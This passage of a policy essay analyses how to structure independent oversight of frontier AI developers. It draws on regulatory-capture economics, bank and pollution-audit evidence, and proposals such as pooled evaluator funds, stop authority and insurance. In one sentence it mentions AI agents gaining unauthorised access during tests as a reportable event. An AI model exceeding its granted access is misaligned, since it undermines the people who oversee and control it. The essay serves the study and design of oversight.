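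*Powerless Intelligence* groups the EU with Britain and the United States because none of them automatically turns a finding into a change in deployment. This is true, but the essay concentrates on the EU's rules for codes of practice and so understates the Commission's powers. A more precise criticism is that the Commission could do nothing about a well-founded alert from the independent scientific panel that advises the AI Office, as FINMA could with its inspection reports. When the panel issues a formal alert about a dangerous model, the Act provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers to investigate.

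Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions were also nearly four times as likely to cover how an AI system is used as what it can do. An authority whose rules cover only use usually cannot act until someone misuses a model.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

A government can also respond forcefully without showing its evidence. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that the government did not intend to license them. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The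 Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

The episode shows that the US government can stop a frontier model. CAISI has no enforcement powers, but its parent department can act within days under a law written for other purposes. Developers now have a reason to take an informal request seriously.

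The government published no evaluation to justify the withdrawal, however, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models were too dangerous in June or had become safe enough by July. The order may have been a sensible precaution that the government lifted after Anthropic fixed a problem. It may equally have been an overreaction, or a way to pressure the company. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

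Secrecy of this kind makes capture easier. If companies don't know which finding would lead to a ban, or what would end one, they have good reason to befriend officials. A company could also lobby for an order against a competitor, and the public would have no evidence for judging whether the order was justified.

Officials have some of the same security reasons as developers to keep evidence secret, and one option the White House considered in May would have put intelligence agencies in charge of reviews. But the government could publish the type of risk, the test the model failed and the condition for lifting the order. A judge with security clearance could examine the rest, as American judges already do in some national security cases.

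### A duty to respond

A legal duty to respond would address both unexplained inaction and unexplained force. The argument for it is that a finding has little practical value unless somebody must answer it. When METR concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds, for example, no outside official had to agree, disagree or do anything. A working duty would have four parts:

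1. The evaluator sends the finding to a named recipient who has the legal authority to act on it.
2. The recipient must decide by a set date, which comes sooner for more dangerous findings.
3. The recipient answers in writing, accepting or rejecting the finding and giving reasons.
4. Ignoring the finding has a consequence, such as a court order, a penalty or an automatic temporary restriction.

*Powerless Intelligence* gives a similar list of what the recipient of a warning needs: authority to act, resources to investigate in time, and accountability if it ignores the warning and harm follows. A recipient can't check a technical claim without staff, and even after checking it can do nothing if it never has to explain its decisions.

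American transport law already imposes most of this duty. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends the Department of Transportation a safety recommendation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days. It must say whether it will carry out the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. The department can refuse, and the main consequence of doing so is public embarrassment, but anyone investigating a later accident can find out which recommendations it rejected and why.

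Banking law specifies how a regulator must act on a finding. If a US bank's capital falls below 2% of its assets, its regulator generally has 90 days to close it or document why another course would be better. Congress introduced this rule in 1991 because regulators had let failing thrifts stay open at growing cost to taxpayers. The rule makes it hard for a regulator to favour a bank, but it works only if the trigger measures the right thing. Washington Mutual lost its depositors' confidence while its reported capital was still above the levels that would have forced its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, to act.

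No measure of AI danger is as well established as capital is for a bank's soundness, so a duty to answer is safer for most findings than an automatic ban. Automatic bans would also increase the pressure on evaluators. A developer that expects a bad finding to stop a release worth billions has more reason to dispute the method, delay access or hire a friendlier assessor. A written answer costs the developer less, but it still prevents the authority from quietly dropping the finding.

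A duty to answer could also overwhelm the authority. If it received 200 findings a month and each took three working days to assess, it would need about 30 full-time specialists. *Powerless Intelligence* describes how a company could exploit the authority's limited capacity by funding so many rival analyses and disputes over method that no warning leads to a decision. The duty should therefore cover only serious findings from evaluators who meet published standards, with a simpler route for everyone else. Whoever applies those standards must be independent of the developers, or developers could use them to exclude critics.

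Written answers can also become a formality, with officials pasting the same paragraph into every reply. To detect this, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. They would also record who overrode a warning and why, and judge that person by their reasoning at the time. An official who considered the evidence properly but turned out to be wrong would have a defence, while one who ignored a warning without giving a reason would not. Without this defence, officials might order a stop after every warning to protect themselves.

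The law must also specify what happens if the deadline passes without an answer. The FDA uses both defaults. A company that wants to begin testing a drug on people may start after 30 days unless the agency objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. In AI, if a release could go ahead once the deadline passed, a developer would benefit from any delay it could cause, for instance by sending the authority thousands of pages in the final week. The developer would have a reason to supply clear evidence quickly if the restriction instead stayed in place until the authority answered. However, an understaffed authority could then block a safe model for months by failing to reply, so the developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision.

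## When dividing a regulator prevents capture: the economic theory

A duty to answer findings does little good if a company has already won over the official who must answer. One remedy is to divide the official's job so that the company has to win over several people instead of one. Economists have used mathematical models since the 1980s to study when this works. The models support dividing a regulator in some circumstances, but they don't support a general rule that every function should be separated.

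### The principal, the supervisor and the firm

The standard model has three parties. A principal, such as a legislature, wants to protect the public. A firm knows what it is doing, but the principal can't see it. A supervisor may discover the truth and reports to the principal, but also cares about their own income and career.

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, illustrated the model with a factory. A worker makes parts, and the owner sees them arrive but can't tell how many are faulty. An engineer tests a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the engineer and the worker can't make private arrangements, the owner can pay the engineer a flat salary. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, so the owner gets an honest report and pays nothing beyond the salary.

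The flat salary becomes a weakness once the worker can do the engineer favours that the owner can't see. Because the engineer gains nothing by being honest, even a small favour can lead to a more positive report. In the extreme case, the engineer can always understate the faults and the owner has no other information about quality. The reports are then worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

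Tirole expected most such favours to take forms other than cash. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who had studied France's state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen usually sided with the workers they were supposed to report on. Long relationships make such exchanges easier to sustain, which is one reason organisations bring in outside consultants or rotate their inspectors.

### The price of an honest report

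Suppose the supervisor has found evidence of a problem, and the firm gains an amount G if the evidence stays hidden. The firm would give up anything less than G in return for silence. The supervisor receives less than the firm gives up, because secret payments are risky and a favour may be worth less to the supervisor than it costs the firm. Let τ (the Greek letter tau) stand for the value that reaches the supervisor from each dollar the firm spends. The supervisor will report honestly if

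reward for reporting ≥ τ × G

If silence is worth $100 million to the firm and τ is 0.3, the reward must be worth at least $30 million. No government would pay an official such a bonus, but the reward can include promotion or a larger budget, and the threat of losing a career for hiding evidence has the same effect. The condition is still hard to meet when one decision can delay a product worth billions.

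A government can also make capture harder by lowering τ, for example by restricting the jobs that supervisors may take afterwards. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show why a firm may prefer to offer jobs rather than bribes. Bribes must stay secret, but a firm's record of hiring lenient regulators is public, which makes its unspoken promise of a job to the next regulator more credible. They find that allowing such jobs depending on what the regulator reported is usually more efficient than banning them completely.

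*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) recommends reducing G, the stake itself. For example, a water company's costs might be lower than it claims, and its regulator might discover this. If the company charges a fixed price and keeps whatever it saves, hiding its low costs is very profitable. If the government instead reimburses most of its actual costs, the company gains less by hiding them but also has less reason to be efficient, so preventing capture this way sacrifices some efficiency even when it succeeds.

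Another option is to keep supervisors away from the firms most likely to capture them. De Chiara, Livio and Ponce (2016) propose letting a bank skip its supervisor's direct assessment if it accepts a set of rules designed so that only banks with a reason to capture the supervisor choose this route. This approach works only if the government can write suitable rules in advance, which is difficult for AI because the technology changes every few months.

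Rewarding a supervisor for reporting problems also requires evidence that others can check, because otherwise the supervisor could profit by inventing problems. Many of these models therefore assume that a supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. That assumption is more realistic for plain facts, such as the contents of a log, than for contested judgments about an AI model's goals.

### Two supervisors who each know half

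Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that dividing oversight between two self-interested regulators can reduce the cost of preventing capture. Each regulator in their model monitors something different, and neither knows what the other has found.

In a simplified example, a firm has two hidden problems, and hiding both is worth $100 million. If one comes out, the authorities will impose most of the restrictions anyway, so hiding the other is worth only $30 million. If τ is again 0.3, a single supervisor who has found both problems needs a reward of $30 million to report them.

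Now suppose two supervisors have each found one problem, and neither knows whether the other will report. If the other reports, silence about the remaining problem is worth $30 million to the firm. If the other has found nothing, silence is worth $70 million, the difference between hiding both problems and hiding one. A supervisor who wants to be certain the firm will agree can therefore ask only for a favour costing the firm up to $30 million. That favour is worth $9 million to the supervisor, so a $9 million reward is enough to secure an honest report. Keeping both supervisors honest costs $18 million instead of $30 million.

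The saving depends on the numbers. If each problem were worth $50 million whether or not the other came out, each supervisor would need $15 million, and the total would be the same as for one supervisor.

Laffont and Martimort's result also requires supervisors to be cautious and make only "safe" offers, which the firm accepts whatever its circumstances. Suppose a supervisor instead asks for the larger favour, worth $21 million to the supervisor, and reports the problem if the firm refuses. If a refusal does the supervisor no harm, this gamble is attractive unless the reward for reporting is also at least $21 million. Two supervisors would then cost $42 million, more than a single supervisor would. A supervisor who demands a bribe has good reason to be cautious because the firm could expose the demand, but one who merely mentions an interest in a future job has much less to fear.

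After the 2008 financial crisis, many governments concentrated bank supervision in their central banks. *Regulatory capture and banking supervision reform* (Boyer and Ponce, 2012) used a similar model to argue for dividing supervision. *Supervision architecture and regulatory capture* (Boyer, 2013) sets out the assumptions. A bank has two independent sources of risk, for instance one that threatens the bank alone and one that threatens the financial system. A supervisor is equally likely to discover each, and a benevolent committee sets the rules and the supervisors' pay. The bank has less to gain from capturing a supervisor who sees only one source, so the expected result with two supervisors is at least as good as with one.

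"At least as good" is a modest conclusion, and it leaves out the cost of running two organisations. The rules also become less distorted for banks of medium risk but more distorted for another group. Boyer adds that a single supervisor might collect better information, though this would also make it more worth capturing.

A second regulator can also help a government keep its promises. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that dividing power between two regulators reduces efficiency in a one-time interaction but makes the terms harder to renegotiate later. This is useful when a company expects to talk a regulator into relaxing a rule, but it also makes obsolete rules harder to change.

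### A second monitor who can find the deal

Supervisors can also divide their work by time. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, modelled a firm that chooses whether to pay for precautions. An inspector may check the firm before an accident, and an investigator may do so afterwards. A firm that avoids an accident earns a reward, such as a good reputation or permission to expand. An inspector who catches it skipping precautions can take the reward away. After a large accident, the firm has nothing left to lose, so the investigator can't punish it.

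In this model, the investigator is useful when the firm might capture the inspector, because a later investigation can reveal both the missing precautions and the deal that hid them. If everyone were honest, hiring the investigator would waste money.

Hiriart and colleagues assume that large favours are disproportionately hard to hide. Suppose a favour that costs the firm x million dollars is worth x − 0.03x² million to the inspector, and that the firm would spend $10 million on average to avoid losing its reward. If one agency does both jobs, it can promise to stay silent both before and after an accident. The firm can then pay $10 million whatever happens. That payment is worth $7 million to the agency, so the agency needs a $7 million reward to report honestly.

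A separate investigator lowers the reward an inspector needs to report honestly. Suppose a careless firm has a 40% chance of an accident and the investigator uncovers the truth after half of accidents. The investigator will then expose the deal in 20% of cases, and the firm gains nothing by promising the inspector a favour in those. To spend the same $10 million on average, the firm must pay $12.5 million in the other 80%. A larger favour is harder to hide, so this one is worth only about $7.8 million when the inspector receives it, or $6.25 million on average. The reward needed for an honest report therefore drops by 11%.

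The saving disappears if large favours are no harder to hide, relative to their size, than small ones. The model also assumes that the inspector and the investigator don't collude with each other, and that each expects the other to be honest. When Hiriart and colleagues let the firm try to capture both, the investigator needs a reward too, and separation helps only in some cases. They also expect separation to lead to more investigations and larger budgets, and the cost of setting up a new agency could outweigh the benefit.

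This is a formal argument for an accident investigator outside the regulator, as in American aviation. It fits the Vioxx case less well, because the FDA office that had approved the drug had a reason to defend its own decision even without favours from Merck. A separate investigator can still help in such a case, but higher rewards for the original reviewers might not.

### What happened when countries shared bank supervision

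Economists have tested these models much less than they have refined them. Fraccaroli's *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans* uses data on 116 countries from 1970 to 2016 to compare the share of bank loans that borrowers were failing to repay when the central bank, another agency or both supervised the banks.

Taking all countries together, sharing supervision made no reliable difference. But in countries with a high risk of capture, the share of bad loans was about 5 percentage points lower when two bodies supervised the banks. We would expect this from Boyer and Ponce's model, because a second supervisor has little to prevent where capture is rare.

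Banks could also have reported few bad loans because captured supervisors let them disguise such loans. Fraccaroli therefore looked at the banks' capital, which lenient supervisors would probably have allowed to fall. Banks under shared supervision in the high-risk countries generally had more capital, which makes this explanation less likely.

The evidence is still fairly weak. Fraccaroli measured the risk of capture with a general index of corruption, and only 13% of the countries had shared supervision in 2016. The few countries that adopted it may have improved their banking systems in other ways at the same time.

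A single supervisor can also be hard to capture if it belongs to a strong institution. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), a European Central Bank working paper, argues that placing supervision inside a central bank seems to shield it from political pressure and capture. Two weak agencies could protect less well against capture than one that can resist pressure from a minister or a large bank.

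The measure of shared supervision also combines different arrangements. Two bodies may both examine the same bank and have the power to act on what they find, or one may collect the information while the other decides what to do. In Germany, for example, the central bank does much of the routine monitoring and a separate agency makes the decisions.

*Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2017) models the second arrangement, with a central authority that relies on local supervisors for information. This arrangement leads to tougher standards, but local supervisors may collect more or less information than before, depending partly on how far their aims differ from the central authority's. An office that expects others to misuse its warnings has less reason to look for problems. Separating sensing from response in AI oversight could therefore weaken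 both, even without capture.

### Why three separate bodies can be weaker than one

Having two supervisors doubles the effort a bank must make to control them only if the bank needs to win over both. If oversight can't work without both supervisors, winning over either one is enough. The popular version of the argument, as given in an Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2020) summary of Fraccaroli's study, omits this condition.

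Suppose one body performs sensing, evaluation and response, and has an 80% chance of avoiding capture by the industry. Oversight then works 80% of the time. Now suppose three bodies perform one function each, and each has an 80% chance of avoiding capture, independently of the others. Oversight fails if the industry captures any one of them, so it works only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the time.

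Redundancy means giving the same job to more than one body, while separation means giving different jobs to different bodies. If two bodies can each perform a function alone, the function fails only if the industry captures both. With a 20% chance of capture for each body, that happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so each function works 96% of the time and all three work at once 88% of the time.

| Arrangement | Chance that oversight works |
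|---|---|
| One body performs all three functions | 80% |
| Three bodies perform one function each | 51% |
| Two bodies perform each function, and either is enough | 88% |
| The same six bodies, with one funder who captures all of them or none | 80% |

The 51% figure assumes that dividing the work leaves each body as easy to capture as before. The models of Laffont and Martimort and of Hiriart and colleagues give reasons to expect an improvement, because each body may have fewer favors to offer and more reason to fear the consequences of offering them. For all three bodies to be as likely to stay independent as the single body, separation would have to cut each one's risk of capture from 20% to about 7%, and the models do not guarantee so large a reduction.

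The comparison may also make the single body look better than it is. The 80% figure assumes the body is either wholly independent or wholly under the industry's influence. If its monitoring staff, testers and decision-makers can each fail separately, one failure can already compromise the whole body, and splitting them into separate agencies wouldn't create that weakness.

Redundancy loses its value when the same pressure can reach every body at once. In the last row of the table, six organisations with different names and managers do no better than one because they share a funder. Real dependence is usually partial. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the funder captures everyone, and the rest of each body's 20% risk is independent. Two bodies for each function then give an 87% chance of success. A third raises this to just under 90%, but adding more could never raise it above 90%, because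 the funder would still capture all of them 10% of the time.

### The price of a second opinion

Overlapping evaluators also raise more false alarms. If each of two evaluators wrongly calls a safe model dangerous 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will do so 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). Across 200 safe releases, the expected number flagged as dangerous rises from 10 to 19.5. Each false alarm could delay a useful product, and after many of them officials would learn to ignore new warnings.

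Requiring both evaluators to agree would cut false alarms to one in 400. But the industry would need to capture only one evaluator to block a true alarm, and the chance that evaluation works would drop from 96% to 64%.

A third body could review each alarm before anyone imposed a lasting restriction. If it also made independent errors 5% of the time, the rate of false alarms surviving review would fall to about 0.5%. But the reviewer would be a new target for capture. If it had the same 80% chance of staying independent, true alarms would survive about 77% of the time (0.96 × 0.8), slightly less often than with a single evaluator and no review. The reviewer should therefore have to publish its reasons for dismissing an alarm, and the evaluator who raised it should be able to appeal.

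Duplication can also make people less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards at nuclear sites could reduce security if each guard relied on the others to notice an intruder. Two evaluators might similarly neglect a difficult test because each expects the other to run it. Explicitly assigning some tests to both evaluators and comparing the results would make this neglect easier to detect.

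### When supervisors should see each other's work

The models seem to conflict over how much supervisors should know about one another. In Laffont and Martimort's model, regulators are harder to capture because neither knows what the other has found, whereas in Hiriart and colleagues' model, the inspector stays honest because the investigator can discover what the inspector has done.

The authority can resolve most of the conflict by having two evaluators examine the same model separately, submit their findings on the same day and only then read each other's evidence. While they work, neither can tell a developer what a favourable report is worth, because neither knows what the other will write. Afterwards, each can point out evidence that the other omitted. Working separately also keeps a confident evaluator from persuading a hesitant one before both have recorded their views.

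Outsiders can do some of this checking. In a paper related to their theory of capture, Laffont and Tirole (1989) include consumers and the media as watchdogs. If the watchdogs can prove in court that an agency favoured a firm, the agency loses its income. Watchdogs investigate only if they have a reason to. A utility's customers have more reason when its prices must cover its costs, because they then pay for any favour the regulator grants it, whereas a subsidy would spread the cost across all taxpayers. Watchdogs also need hard evidence, which they are more likely to get from a public hearing than from a redacted report.

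Letting several organisations see a problem doesn't help if they all depend on the same company. METR and Transluce have different sources of money, but both need OpenAI's permission to work inside OpenAI, so the company could exclude both. An organisation with a legal right of access would not share that weakness. Suppose two evaluators depend on the same permission and there is a 20% chance that the developer uses it to silence both. Adding ten more evaluators that need the developer's permission would leave the chance that somebody reports a danger at 80%, but adding one with its own right of access would raise it to 92%, even if that evaluator reported the danger only 60% of the time.

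## Proposals for separating the functions in AI oversight

An evaluator with its own legal right of access still depends on whoever chooses it, pays it and decides what to do about its findings. How much of that dependence a proposal would remove can be judged by asking who appoints the evaluator, who pays it, who grants it access, who publishes its findings, who acts on them and who can dismiss it. Under the White House Accord, the developer fills most of these roles.

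The main proposals include a compulsory fund and an insurance market, and nobody has yet tried any of them on a frontier developer. The best evidence that such changes make evaluators more honest comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat pollution experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The state's Pollution Control Board certified the auditors and could disqualify those who cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

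Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board on an alternative. They took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
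3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges re-measure pollution at a sample of these plants too. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit:

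| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditor's report | Re-measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hired the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers assigned the auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings from plants that hired their own auditors falsely showed compliance. The new system, which assigned auditors to plants, cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. An influx of more honest auditors can't explain the improvement, because many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that hired them.

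The plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the Board penalised plants. It imposed its harshest measures, such as cutting off electricity, in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Honest evaluation therefore seems to have changed behaviour mainly where harsh penalties were likely.

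The estimated effect on pollution is less certain than the estimated effect on honesty. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the pollution estimate to about 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues also could not tell how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing. They think the changes depend on one another. Without re-measurement, for example, a factory could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen.

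Two years may also have been too short for auditors and the colleges checking them to start colluding. Gujarat nevertheless adopted random assignment and rechecking in 2015, and software now assigns the auditors so that officials have no say in the choice. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the tested system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

Random rechecks would work less well in AI because there are so few evaluations. With a 20% chance of a recheck at each plant, an auditor who falsified reports on ten plants would have an 89% chance of at least one recheck. An AI evaluator who misreported two models would have only a 36% chance. A second team would therefore have to check most major AI evaluations, which is affordable when there are so few. The accuracy bonus is harder to copy because competent AI evaluators can disagree about a model's goals, whereas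 two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar results. Paying evaluators for agreement would penalise one who found a danger that everyone else had missed.

### A pooled fund that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues would bring central payment and assignment to AI. Companies whose systems require verification would pay a compulsory fee in advance, which would rise with the amount of work. Neither the companies nor the independent verification organisations (IVOs) would help govern the fund. An evaluation would proceed as follows:

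1. The fund's administrator invites IVOs to bid. Each bid is a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence the IVO will need.
2. A committee whose members serve fixed terms chooses the IVO. It compares prices only among bids that meet the technical requirements.
3. If the company refuses to provide some of the evidence, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision. The IVO may also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company can't pass by withholding information.
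4. The administrator pays the IVO for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds.
5. The company and the body that licenses IVOs receive the full report, as does a regulator or court if corrective action is needed. The public receives a statement of the result and its limitations.

The fund would also hold a reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use, so the reserve could pay for rechecks like those in Gujarat.

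One model for this fund is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of public companies. Public companies and broker-dealers must pay fees to support it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its budget. The PCAOB shows that a law can make an industry pay for oversight it does not control. But it is not a good precedent for assigning evaluators, because its fees pay for inspecting the auditors, while each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Gujarat is a precedent for assignment, but it involved hundreds of small and medium-sized factories rather than a handful of companies with great political influence.

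Under the proposal, companies would neither pay their evaluators directly nor choose them, but the fund's administrator, though separately governed, would be part of the body that licenses IVOs. That body would also review the quality of each IVO's work, and its reviews would influence who got the next assignment. A company with influence over the body could therefore deprive a critical evaluator of work without getting the evaluator's licence revoked. Kalkar and colleagues would have a public authority approve the fund's budget and independent auditors check its accounts every year. These safeguards would make misuse easier to detect, but the fund would still sit within the licensing body unless it were placed in a different institution.

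Kalkar and colleagues treat an IVO's findings as "evidence, not verdicts", and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what to do with them. This keeps evaluators from also deciding the consequences, but unless the law creates a duty to respond, a fund could pay for excellent reports that nobody acts on.

### A supervisor with the power to stop a developer

A regulator may need weeks to act on an evaluator's report, and a developer could finish training a model or release it in that time. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore give stop authority to an outside team that already works inside the developer. A published list would limit the team's power to three kinds of action:

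- starting a training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model whose capabilities exceed a set level
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox

A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, then to an independent outside body, with a deadline at each step. The person with the power to order a stop would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. Developers would contribute to a pooled fund that would pay the team.

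The power to order a stop should sit outside the company because the developer would bear the whole cost of a delay but only part of the harm from an accident. Suppose a ten-day stop costs the developer $100 million, and an accident would cause $10 billion of harm, of which the developer would pay $500 million. Society gains from the stop if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the accident, but a developer that considers only its own losses would want the chance to be above 20%. Between those figures, honest managers with accurate information could still make the wrong decision for the public.

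A supervisor has the opposite bias, toward stopping too often, because it loses nothing from an unnecessary stop but would be blamed for a disaster. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore keep emergency stops short, let only the independent body extend them, and give the developer a right to a fast appeal. They would also record and review the supervisor's decisions not to act, because Credit Suisse's supervisor had strong powers that it did not fully use.

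The arrangement could begin with a contract, before any legislature acts. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house settled payments between banks, examined its members and could suspend or expel them. Expulsion was a serious threat because banks needed the clearing house for their daily business. An AI developer has no similar need to belong to a supervisory scheme, so it could withdraw when a stop became expensive, or move the work to a country the contract did not cover. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business, which would give developers a reason to stay. They accept that only a law would bind an unwilling company, and that the stops on training and release should take effect only when enough developers have signed.

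This proposal separates the supervisor from the company but gives one team a part in sensing, evaluation and response, which makes it faster. It conflicts with the strong claim for separation, but the theory of divided supervisors gives no general reason to expect that a separate team for each function would do better.

The independent body is the less finished part of the plan. In the main proposal, it runs the fund, decides what counts as a completed review and extends emergency stops. But the suggested founding terms describe a body of five to seven people that judges companies' public answers about who holds control, does not inspect models and is "not a regulator". Such a body would struggle to decide whether a training run should stay halted. The funding terms are more concrete. No contributor may supply more than 20% of the money, so developers alone could finance the body only if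 at least five took part. Large investors would also have to pay, which makes the limit easier to meet.

Sawaf argued in May 2026 that the judging function must lie outside the system it governs. A supervisor who works inside the developer's offices can meet this requirement if the developer can neither dismiss nor pay them, but the Accord's internal safety teams cannot meet it. Being outside is not sufficient, since the rating agencies were outside the banks whose securities they overrated.

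### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that private regulators compete to oversee AI developers. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would write the detailed rules and check compliance. The government would monitor the results and revoke the licence of any regulator that performed badly.

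Supporters argue that legislators know less about AI than developers do and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Private regulators that compete for business have a reason to find cheaper and better methods. AI Frontiers traces the current bills on independent verification organizations (IVOs) to these ideas. The policy writer Dean Ball compared a version of this approach to bank supervision, and Fathom, a nonprofit, turned that version into model legislation.

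Regulatory markets would separate the public decision about how much risk to accept from the technical work of keeping risk within that limit. Developers would no longer set their own pass mark. But they would still choose and pay their regulator, and could replace it, so the market could reward leniency as well as efficiency. American banks had a similar choice when they could switch to the Office of Thrift Supervision.

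Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by watching outcomes, which works better for common harms than for rare ones. Suppose a strict private regulator keeps the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, while a lax one lets it rise to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% under the strict regulator and 90% under the lax one. The government would therefore learn almost nothing from such a decade about which kind of regulator it had licensed. It could learn more from frequent, smaller events, such as agents gaining unauthorised access during tests, but only if developers had to report them.

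A government could keep the private regulators but remove their incentive to please developers. It could assign regulators to developers, as Gujarat does with its auditors, and have the regulators compete for licences on the quality of their work. This would reduce some of the pressure to cut costs, but that pressure is also the feature most likely to make regulators lenient.

### Insurers in place of hired auditors

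AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance because insurers can lose their own money if they underestimate a risk. Developers would have to insure against harm their models might cause. Before setting a price, an insurer could examine a developer's models and safeguards, then charge more if the safeguards are weak or refuse to insure the developer.

Insurers may also value precautions that a single company would neglect. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant, which also protects the neighbours. The homeowner has little reason to count that added benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains from all the protection. An insurer with several AI developers as clients could similarly profit from paying for safety research that helps them all.

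This incentive weakens once the damage exceeds the policy's limit. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that causes $100 billion of harm. The insurer's expected loss is $1 million a year, while the expected harm is $100 million. The insurer would gain from eliminating the risk only if that cost less than $1 million a year, though society should be willing to spend up to 100 times as much. Insurance therefore suits fraud, faulty advice and moderate accidents better than the catastrophes that most bills on IVOs concern.

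AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more capital through catastrophe bonds, which regulators could require as a condition of a licence. Investors would place money in a separate company and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined catastrophe occurred, they would lose some or all of their money. The price of the bonds would also show the public how dangerous investors thought a developer was. However, a developer could meet the requirement cheaply by defining a catastrophe narrowly, so someone else would have to write the definition.

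Insurers are reluctant to cover even ordinary AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes this reluctance to a lack of information, since insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify clients' security. A law requiring cover that nobody would sell would amount to a ban unless the government provided the insurance itself.

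Insurers would still need evaluators. Under mandatory insurance, those evaluators would work for a client that loses money when they miss a danger, which is a real improvement over working for the developer. But the developer could move to an insurer with less demanding evaluators, and an insurer has little reason to publish findings that would help its competitors. Regulators could require insurers to share serious findings as a condition of selling this insurance.

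### An industry-funded standards body

A single oversight body would keep developers from choosing a more lenient one. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body for the United States, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA oversees the brokerage firms that fund it, under the supervision of the SEC. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA.

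FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, and public members outnumber industry representatives on its board. A similar AI body could therefore have far more authority than an auditor the developer hires. But the requirement Nguyen and colleagues describe is only that developers take part in the process. Unless the rules also specified what happens after a bad result, a developer could submit a dangerous model for testing and then release it.

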